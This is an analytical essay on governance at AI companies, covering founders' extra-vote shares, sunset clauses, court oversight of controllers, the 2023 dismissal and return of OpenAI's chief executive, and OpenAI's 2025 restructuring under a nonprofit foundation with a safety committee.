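In 2023 Meta's researchers wanted to train its Llama models on Library Genesis, a large online collection of pirated books. Internal documents unsealed in January 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by authors, show that employees described the collection as pirated and worried that using it would weaken the company's position with regulators. According to one memo, the AI team got approval after the question went up to "MZ". In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on the training itself, though on narrow grounds. A chief executive without extra votes might have made the same choice, but Zuckerberg's extra votes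 meant that Meta's directors could not have held him accountable for a bad one.

The clearest example involving Musk is the merger of xAI into SpaceX on 2 February 2026, when he controlled both companies. According to the prospectus, the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. It also accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending that year, and for about three-quarters of it in the first three months of 2026. SpaceX's investors, who had backed a rocket and satellite company, became the main funders of an AI developer whose co-founders were already leaving.

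The merger also increased Musk's votes. SpaceX took over an xAI award that would have given him one-vote shares as the company's value rose. In March, SpaceX replaced the award with 302 million ten-vote shares. These carry nearly 5% of the company's votes, which Musk can already cast although the shares have not vested.

Page and Brin are a weaker example, because they seem to persuade Alphabet's managers more often than they overrule them. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had called them in after ChatGPT's success, and that they approved plans to add chatbot features to Google's search engine. They had left their executive posts three years earlier, and former executives do not usually approve product plans.

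### Founders who own the company outright

Liang Wenfeng doesn't need shares with extra votes to control DeepSeek. Chinese company records from early 2025 showed that he held about 84% of the company, much of it through partnerships he controls. With one vote per share, DeepSeek could sell new investors about 40% of the enlarged company before Liang lost his majority. Chinese law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's charter or merge it, and Liang could no longer make those decisions alone once new investors held about 21%.

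An owner like Liang has no voting gap. He bears most of the loss from a commercial mistake, so he has more reason to be careful with the company's money than a controller with a tenth of the shares, but no more reason to be careful about other people. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and Liang would bear as small a share of the harm from a dangerous release as anyone else. Nobody else at DeepSeek can dismiss him, so idiosyncratic risk is at least as high as at Meta.

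MiniMax, a Chinese developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, also has shares with extra votes, which the exchange there calls weighted voting rights. Hong Kong limits them more strictly than the American exchanges do. Under the rules in force when MiniMax listed, a share could carry at most ten votes, and the holders of such shares had to be directors and together own at least 10% of the company at listing. With ten votes per share, that minimum stake gives them 52.6% of the votes, slightly more than they need for control.

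Hong Kong also requires the extra votes to end if the holder dies, becomes incapacitated or leaves the board, so MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, cannot leave his extra votes to his heirs. Some decisions, including the appointment of independent directors and auditors, are made with one vote per share. If Musk had listed SpaceX in Hong Kong, its charter's terms on inheritance and electing directors would have broken the exchange's rules.

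### What extra votes do to a company's value

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled a list of American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002. Insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profits. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes for the same claim.

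Insiders who want extra votes may run different kinds of business from those who don't. To account for this, the three economists predicted which companies would have dual-class shares from facts settled around the time of listing, such as whether the company's name included a person's name. The resulting estimates were about the same size but statistically less certain. The finding probably holds, but it is less firm than people who quote it often suggest.

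Bebchuk and Kastiel's *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) explains why the gap between a founder's votes and ownership might do damage. Suppose a decision gives the controller a private benefit B and costs the company L. A controller who owns a fraction f of the company bears only fL of that cost, so they gain from going ahead whenever B is greater than fL. If the private benefit is worth $1 billion, a controller with half of the shares gains as long as the cost to the company is below $2 billion. At Zuckerberg's 13.5% the limit is about $7.4 billion, and at 5% it is $20 billion. The benefit could be cash, the prestige of building the most capable AI system, or the satisfaction of beating a rival.

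Bebchuk and Kastiel accept that extra votes may be worthwhile at first, when a founder has a vision that investors don't yet understand. They object to extra votes that never expire, because a founder's advantage tends to fade as the market changes, and a founder who sells shares over the years bears less of the cost of staying too long. They discuss Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom with about a tenth of its shares. In 2016 he was in his nineties, and relatives and associates were fighting in court over whether he was mentally competent.

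Two later studies support the point about age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, found that dual-class companies were worth more at listing than similar single-class ones, but that this advantage disappeared over roughly the next six to nine years, while the voting gap tended to widen. *Sticking Around Too Long?*, by Kim and Michaely, found that young dual-class companies were at least as efficient as their peers, but that older ones fell behind on profit margins, innovation and productivity.

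Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has collected data that look much more favorable to founders. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. So did 41% of all newly listed companies, up from about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with dual-class shares have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed comparable shares by 2.4 points.

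Both sets of findings can be true because valuation studies measure how high the price is, while return studies measure how it changes after investors have paid it. Suppose two companies have identical profits, but investors value one at $100 and the other at $90 because they distrust its controlling founder. If both businesses then grow by 10% a year, investors in both earn 10% a year. The founder's control has still reduced the company's value by 10%, but the founder and the early backers bore that loss at listing.

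This explains why returns need not be lower, but not why they have been higher. For returns to be higher, the companies must have done better on average than investors expected. Founders with the most promising businesses can insist on extra votes because investors are eager to buy anyway, so extra votes may be a sign of a good company rather than the reason it does well. A few enormous successes can also raise an average substantially. Three years is also well within the period in which Cremers and colleagues found dual-class companies doing well.

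Google listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both are past the age at which the average advantage disappears, although Alphabet's success shows how much individual companies can differ from the average. SpaceX listed only in June 2026, so the research gives its shareholders less reason to worry for now. The research doesn't measure harm to people who own no shares. Releasing an AI model recklessly could raise a company's value if outsiders bore the damage, and a founder who refused to do so could lower it.

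### Rules that end the extra votes

A sunset clause ends a founder's extra votes. Some clauses take effect after a set time, usually a number of years after listing. Others take effect when the founder dies, retires or leaves the board, as in Hong Kong, or when the founder's stake falls below a set level. Conversion on sale is somewhat similar to this last kind, but affects only the shares sold.

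Kim and Michaely thought that most of the clauses companies had adopted to end extra votes were ineffective. This is probably because the founder usually agrees to the clause before listing and has little reason to accept one that would end their control. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that extra votes end after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. A founder whom investors still trust would then keep control.

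A clause that applies at death or retirement stops control from passing to heirs but does nothing about a founder who stays in office and makes bad decisions. A time limit would end that founder's control, but the seven years that investor groups often suggest is a very long time in AI. With a seven-year limit at SpaceX, Musk would keep control until 2033. A founder might also rush to finish risky projects before the deadline.

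A sunset on founders' extra votes at an AI developer would also give control to ordinary investors, who might press for faster releases than a cautious founder would. Anthropic's founders' share ends when too few founders remain, but the trust's power to elect directors has no expiry date, so investors would not elect the whole board. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no similar trust.

### What courts can stop

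Delaware law puts some limits on a controlling shareholder. The controller owes duties to the company and its other shareholders, and a court can review any deal in which the controller has a personal interest. Under the strictest review, the controller must prove that both the price and the process were fair.

Tesla's purchase of SolarCity in 2016 went through this kind of review. Musk was SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder, and he also ran Tesla. Tesla shareholders sued, and at a full trial Musk had to show that the deal was fair. He won in 2022, and Delaware's supreme court upheld the decision in 2023.

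Another, more effective suit challenged a 2016 plan by Facebook, as Meta was then called, to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth without losing control. The plaintiffs' evidence included text messages in which Marc Andreessen, a director on the committee negotiating for the other shareholders, coached Zuckerberg during the talks. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. The plan also included a sunset clause that would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes some time after he stopped leading the company, so the plaintiffs lost that protection when Facebook dropped it. Andreessen is still a Meta director, and the board counts him as independent.

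These duties apply mainly to self-dealing. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision made in good faith by informed people without a conflict of interest, and a decision to release a model would normally qualify. A shareholder could more easily challenge the price one Musk company paid for another than anything the combined company then did with its AI.

In March 2025 Delaware relaxed its rules on self-dealing. Until then, a controller who wanted a court to apply its most lenient review needed the approval of both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Now either one is enough, unless the controller is buying out the public shareholders. The law also makes it harder to dispute the independence of a director who meets the stock exchange's independence test. A plan like Facebook's might now go ahead with only a committee's approval, without a separate vote by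 outside shareholders.

Delaware was worried about losing companies. In January 2024 one of its judges struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas the next month. Tesla followed in June, and in early 2025 the press reported that Meta was considering leaving too. Delaware's supreme court restored the pay package in December 2025.

Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3%, for anyone suing on its behalf. SpaceX chose the maximum, which was worth about $53 billion at its listing price. A shareholder who meets that threshold must still overcome a legal presumption that the directors acted properly, and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX's bylaws also send disputes to a specialised Texas business court or to arbitration. They rule out jury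 trials, and bar class actions unless the company agrees. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that courts may not enforce all of these provisions, but few investors are likely to spend the money to test them.

### Votes on ending extra votes

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet regularly propose giving every share one vote. The versions in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and its Alphabet counterpart ask the board to phase in the change within seven years, or on another timetable the board can justify. Neither proposal is binding, so a board could ignore it even if shareholders passed it.

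None of these proposals has passed. Meta's board opposed the 2026 proposal, arguing that the share structure lets it focus on the long term and that its independent directors already protect other shareholders. Barchart (2026) reported that shareholders voted down the outside proposals at the May meeting. At the turnout Meta disclosed, even unanimous support from outside investors would have given the proposal only about 34% of the votes.

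The results are more useful as a measure of what outside shareholders want. According to PRI, supporters of an earlier proposal at Meta calculated that 84% of outside shareholders had backed equal voting in 2024. At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, the proposal won about 31% of the votes, an estimated 96% of those not held by insiders. The figures show that a large majority of shareholders without extra votes don't want the founders to keep theirs. They don't show that the extra votes have harmed these investors, because they bought the shares knowing about the structure and many are index funds that can't easily sell.

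SpaceX's shareholders may not get even that poll. To put a proposal on the ballot, they must hold 3% of the voting shares, worth $53 billion at the listing price, for at least six months. They must also ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support. Everyone other than Musk holds about 18% of the votes combined, so nobody can formally propose reducing Musk's power without asking him to vote for it.

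## Why OpenAI's board could not remove Sam Altman in 2023

In 2023 Sam Altman had no extra votes and no direct stake in OpenAI. On Friday 17 November, four of the nonprofit's six directors voted to dismiss him. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of those four directors had left the board.

Most of the detail has emerged since then, much of it through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. By then, most of the people involved in Altman's dismissal had testified under oath. Several of them had money or a reputation at stake, and their accounts conflict in places.

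### Four votes out of six

Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three held no equity in OpenAI.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, which a user of the forum LessWrong posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023 and had not been replaced by November. This reduced the board from nine members to six, so four votes became enough to remove Altman.

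Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever confided in her, and that the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified to similar concerns and said the directors doubted whether they could believe what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). GeekWire found in the court documents that both women had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. Altman responded that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about that release. He denied being dishonest.

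Much of the other evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo, mostly from screenshots she had given him, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing format, because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear if he heard about them.

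The Chinese magazine China Entrepreneur's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) retells the account of the board's deliberations in journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed about 260 people. The directors considered milder steps than firing Altman. Toner suggested giving him specific targets and judging him after 12 months, but Sutskever thought he would meet the targets and go on managing in the same way. The directors also discussed taking Brockman off the board.

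Altman was unhappy about a paper Toner co-wrote, which compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. According to Hao, Altman told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board. Sutskever asked that director, who denied having said so. The outside directors had few sources of information about the company apart from Altman, and now they could not rely on him to report one another's opinions accurately.

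This dispute may also explain the board's haste, since a new director friendly to Altman could have ended the majority against him. In his deposition, Sutskever instead attributed the rushed process to the directors' inexperience.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked much of the memo. He had not spoken to several people whose experiences it described, and it had not occurred to him to do so. One section accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, but Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through one. Because so much of the four directors' evidence came from one executive, their opinions were less independent than four votes suggest. Toner and McCauley, however, had themselves experienced learning about things late.

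### From Friday to Wednesday

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati about their decision on a video call and asked her to become interim chief executive. According to Hao, she accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to Microsoft and the other executives.

Sutskever dismissed Altman on a video call at noon Pacific time on Friday. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision immediately, and the only reason it gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, learned of the decision from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

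Two hours later, at a staff meeting, Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific incident had led to the dismissal. Sutskever replied that he could not give details and told staff to reread the announcement. Brockman, who had lost his board seat but was supposed to stay on as president, resigned that day, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

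On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. That weekend, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and did not know which side had suggested it. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

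By Sunday Murati was working to reverse Altman's removal, which had made her chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports, based on her text messages with Altman, that she had rehired him. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

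On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the directors a letter demanding that they resign and reinstate Altman. The signatories said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. Field puts the final number above 750.

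Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter. Sutskever signed too, and told the court in 2026 that he was trying to save the company from destruction. The other three directors still had a majority without him, and on Monday night they were still refusing to resign.

They agreed to a deal on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. D'Angelo stayed as a director, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. A week later, OpenAI announced a review of the events and a non-voting observer seat on the board for Microsoft.

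Altman had to give up his board seat to return as chief executive. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned him that his future would depend on Larry Summers, whom Smith considered too unpredictable. Altman texted that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he would accept it to save the company. He got his board seat back in March 2024, when the review of his firing ended.

### Trust or safety

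The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for a committee of Taylor and Summers, holding dozens of interviews and reading more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

WilmerHale concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted quickly, without warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

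Later testimony makes the distinction between trust and safety look less clear. Murati testified that Altman had not told her the truth about whether a new model needed approval from the deployment safety board, the internal group that vetted risky releases, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman misled her on safety review*. A director who believed her could lose confidence in Altman's oversight of safety without thinking any particular product was dangerous.

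Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back, so there is reason for some caution about the review they supervised. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The review's conclusions also did not entirely favor Altman, because WilmerHale found that the old board's public explanation had been accurate. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers distinguished issues of trust from issues of safety.

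### Keeping the chief executive or an empty company

Investors could not legally reverse the dismissal. Some considered suing, but they had little leverage and no control, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft had no vote either. Its approval rights covered matters such as mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure, but evidently not the choice of chief executive.

But the board could not make employees stay, and they had a great deal of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times OpenAI's valuation in April. The sale was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) considered it "as good as dead" without Altman. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* estimated that key employees' stakes would have been worth at least $10 million each. Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman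 back to OpenAI* (2023) pointed out that other investors also had influence mostly through these employees.

Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to train and run its models, and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Employees who moved to Microsoft could have continued much of their work on the same kind of machines. Microsoft could offer its resources to the people who left, so it didn't have to threaten to cut OpenAI off.

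The directors' decision can be written as a simple calculation. Let V be the value of OpenAI to the nonprofit's mission with Altman in charge, W its value with a new chief executive and the staff still in place, and E the value of what happens if most of the staff leave. The directors dismissed Altman because they believed W was greater than V. If p is the probability that the staff would really go, the board should stand firm when

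(1 − p)W + pE > V, or p < (W − V)/(W − E)

Suppose the board rates OpenAI without Altman at 100 if the staff stay and 0 if they leave en masse, and rates OpenAI with Altman reinstated at 50. It should then stand firm only if it thinks a mass departure is less likely than not. If it considers Altman less of a problem and rates his reinstatement at 80, it should give in once the probability of a mass departure passes 20%.

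The directors did not have to see a mass resignation as a bad outcome. On the night Shear took over, Murati texted Altman that they did not care if everyone quit. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner answered that it would be consistent. The employees quoted a similar remark in their letter as evidence against the board, but a nonprofit set up to make AI benefit humanity could reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. A director who preferred an OpenAI without its staff to one led by Altman would have had no reason to bring him back, even if everyone was certain to leave.

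Microsoft's offer undermined that argument. The employees might otherwise have scattered among several companies, but the offer would have let most of them continue the same work together, under Altman, at a company with no nonprofit board. Even a director who was willing to see OpenAI close might then have considered its collapse worse than Altman's return. If E fell to 20, the board should give in once the probability of a mass departure passed 62.5%. The offer also raised that probability by giving every employee somewhere to go.

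Toner testified that the offer had "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission and had made the employees' threats much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). By Monday night the board had to choose between reinstating Altman and losing almost all of the company's employees.

### How many would have left

The board never found out whether the staff would have resigned. The letter said only that the signatories "may choose to resign", according to Fortune (2023). A person who signs after hundreds of colleagues takes little risk. The Associated Press also could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted. One former employee later told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees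 confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Many staff apparently did not want to work at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic.

However, Brockman and several senior researchers had resigned on Friday, before Microsoft offered them anything. Losing far fewer than 97% of employees could also have been fatal to OpenAI. Brookings' *Researchers United* cites an AI specialist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. If even a quarter of the signatories had followed through, including most of OpenAI's best researchers, a new chief executive would have had little of the company left to run.

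Each employee's choice also depended on what the others did. An employee who left alone would have given up a valuable stake in the company, but that stake would have lost much of its value if everyone else left. The letter showed employees how many of their colleagues might go, so the threat to leave became more believable as more people signed.

### What would have had to be different

Altman's dismissal would probably have lasted if enough senior researchers and executives had been willing to work for someone else. Murati was in the best position to persuade them. According to Hao, the directors believed she was already handling much of the daily work and that OpenAI could go on without Altman. But they gave her less than a day to prepare and apparently had no commitment from her to defend the decision publicly.

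Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after Altman's dismissal and showed no interest in telling her team that she had helped cause it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said she had raised concerns about Altman's management, and that she supported his return because she thought the company was at risk of falling apart.

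The employees' letter and Toner's testimony also seem to conflict on why Murati lost the interim job. The employees complained that the board had replaced her against the company's interests, but Toner testified that Murati did not want to continue unless the board could legitimise its decision. Both could be true, since the directors would not have accepted an interim chief executive who wanted them to explain themselves and had meanwhile rehired Altman, even if she had been willing to stay.

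The board would have been in a much stronger position if Microsoft had stayed neutral. Salesforce also offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI (Fortune, 2023), but it could not offer them Altman and Brockman as leaders or a licence to OpenAI's work. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep the team together and away from competitors (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*), but even without such a demand, his offer to hire OpenAI's staff made reinstatement likely.

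Atkins reported that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion, while GeekWire, citing his deposition, put the offer's cost at about $25 billion. Both figures were around twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so the company may not have hired everyone on those terms. Nadella called the move the best of several bad choices.

The outcome is less clear if the share sale had already closed. Employees would have had less to lose from Altman's departure, and so less reason to sign the letter, but they would also have been rich enough to resign without worrying about their next job.

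### A weak structure or a badly run dismissal

OpenAI's structure helps explain Altman's return, because it kept the board's legal authority intact while giving the staff and the main investor strong reasons to resist it. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm to raise money, and most employees signed new contracts that included equity, as Hao recounts. The directors had no financial interest in the company, but they depended on the work of employees whose financial interest in it was growing. Microsoft came to supply both money and computing power.

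Other boards dismiss founders even when employees own shares and investors object. OpenAI's directors also made mistakes that the company's structure did not cause. They did not question Altman or most of the witnesses named in the memo, and they did not tell Microsoft in time to negotiate. They gave the staff one vague sentence of explanation and replaced the interim chief executive within two days. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

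Nadella called the board's handling of Altman's firing "amateur city" and said he never received a specific explanation for it. He had an interest in making the directors look incompetent, but Sutskever, who had voted with them to fire Altman, also criticized the process as rushed.

The board's secrecy was partly reasonable. If the directors had consulted other executives or investors, someone would probably have told Altman, who could have rallied his supporters before the vote. Giving staff the details might have exposed Murati as a source before she was ready to admit it. It is difficult for a board to build support in secret when nearly everyone it might consult works for the chief executive or depends on the chief executive's success.

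It is therefore hard to separate the board's structure from how directors used it. Hao reports that OpenAI no longer held the regular office hours at which staff could speak to directors, which had stopped during the pandemic. With their own channels to staff, their own lawyers and a successor who had agreed to support them publicly, directors could have investigated more quietly and explained themselves sooner. None of this would have required a new charter, and neither would warning Microsoft earlier, although the warning might have reached Altman within minutes.

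Some evidence suggests that a fuller explanation from the board would not have been enough to remove Altman. In 2026, the memo and the testimony of Murati, Toner and McCauley came out in open court, and he kept his job. This is weak evidence, because by then some of his critics had left, the company was much larger, and a different board had already endorsed him. In November 2023, the same material might have persuaded some undecided employees not to sign the letter supporting him, but it probably would not have persuaded Microsoft.

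The evidence suggests that the board failed to remove Altman more because it handled the dismissal badly than because OpenAI's structure made his removal impossible. The structure did leave the directors little room for error, with Microsoft, a major investor, ready to hire the whole staff over a weekend. The nonprofit still controls the board of OpenAI's business under the structure adopted in 2025, so a similar dismissal would depend on many of the same people.

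### Staff and investors as a check

The employees may also have been right to intervene. Four directors with nobody above them had tried to replace the head of a major company on partly second-hand evidence, and the people who would bear the consequences objected. Such objections are one remedy for idiosyncratic risk, which can come from a small board as well as from a chief executive. The employees knew the company from the inside, while Toner and McCauley visited mainly for board meetings and sometimes did not attend in person.

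The essay *Researchers United* makes a broader case for the power of technical staff, who understand the technology best, are scarce, and often have less reason than their leaders to put the share price first. It suggests giving employees a board representative, who might have warned the directors how colleagues would react to Altman's removal.

The 2023 letter falls some way short of this ideal. Its signatories had not seen the evidence against Altman, and many expected a large payment that depended on his return. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that millions of dollars were at stake. The directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, while employees could reasonably care about other things, such as a mortgage or a colleague's job. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that if the allegations about the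 skipped safety review and incomplete information were true, no nonprofit board should have tolerated that conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

The case for Microsoft as a check is weaker, since Nadella had a duty to Microsoft's shareholders and none to OpenAI's mission. While negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella and other Microsoft executives. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Nadella later testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed the new ones.

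When asked why none of his board candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she was concerned that the replacement directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The people who stopped the board from using its power thus helped choose its next members, who were less likely to share the old directors' concerns.

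Murati and Sutskever were the two signatories who knew most about the case against Altman. Sutskever had written it and Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but both said they supported his return because they feared OpenAI would collapse without him. Sutskever's stake in the company had grown to about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), though he denied that losing his equity had worried him. If their explanations are honest, the letter was a poor measure of how many employees thought Altman should run the company, because people could sign it out of fear of a collapse that each signature made more likely.

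## How a nonprofit controls OpenAI since 2025

The nonprofit whose board tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023 still chooses the directors of OpenAI's business. In October 2025 it became the OpenAI Foundation and gave up direct control of most commercial decisions. In return it received a much larger share of the company's value and a set of safety powers that two state attorneys general can enforce.

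### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

Until 2025 the nonprofit's board managed the for-profit arm directly and could give it orders on any subject. Investors' profits were capped, and any excess would go to the nonprofit, which otherwise owned only about 2% of the business, according to press reports from 2023. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most kinds of valuable work as well as people.

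In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that funded health care, education and science. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to step in. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to remove the cap on profits. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent ten days later, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

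The attorneys general of Delaware and California had considerable bargaining power because they oversee charities. In Delaware, the attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) explained that an investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of 2025. A lawsuit from either state could have delayed that.

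Both attorneys general agreed not to object, and the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Critics worry that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

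The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N stock, which are separate from its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and let it remove them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former employee who had opposed the original plan, points to a charter clause that also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board this way in any 12 months.

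If every ordinary share carries one vote, removing a director the Foundation supported would require about 90% of the votes held by other shareholders. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, most of which appear in both the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's statement. The company must have the same mission as the Foundation, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. They balance the two on everything else, like the directors of any public benefit corporation.

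The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue more Class N stock. It needs the same approval to create shares that vote on directors, except in some acquisitions. Managers therefore could not give Altman a founder's voting power over the board without the Foundation's consent.

The attorneys general mostly get information rather than a veto. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any significant cut in its Class N rights. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the plan, but would have to go to court to stop it. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

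### A committee that can halt a release

The Foundation has its most direct power over the company's products through its Safety and Security Committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that the committee can require safeguards, and can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

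It is somewhat unclear how this fits with the chief executive's right to make release decisions. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a release can go ahead unless somebody intervenes. But in the memorandum, OpenAI promised a contract that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security, in line with earlier practice. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell whether a release needs the committee's agreement in advance, or whether a military contract, for example, counts as "safety and security".

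The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models before their final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this testimony in an otherwise critical review of the first ten months. The testimony suggests that the committee does examine models before release, but it is weaker evidence of how a dispute would go, because the company apparently accepted each delay.

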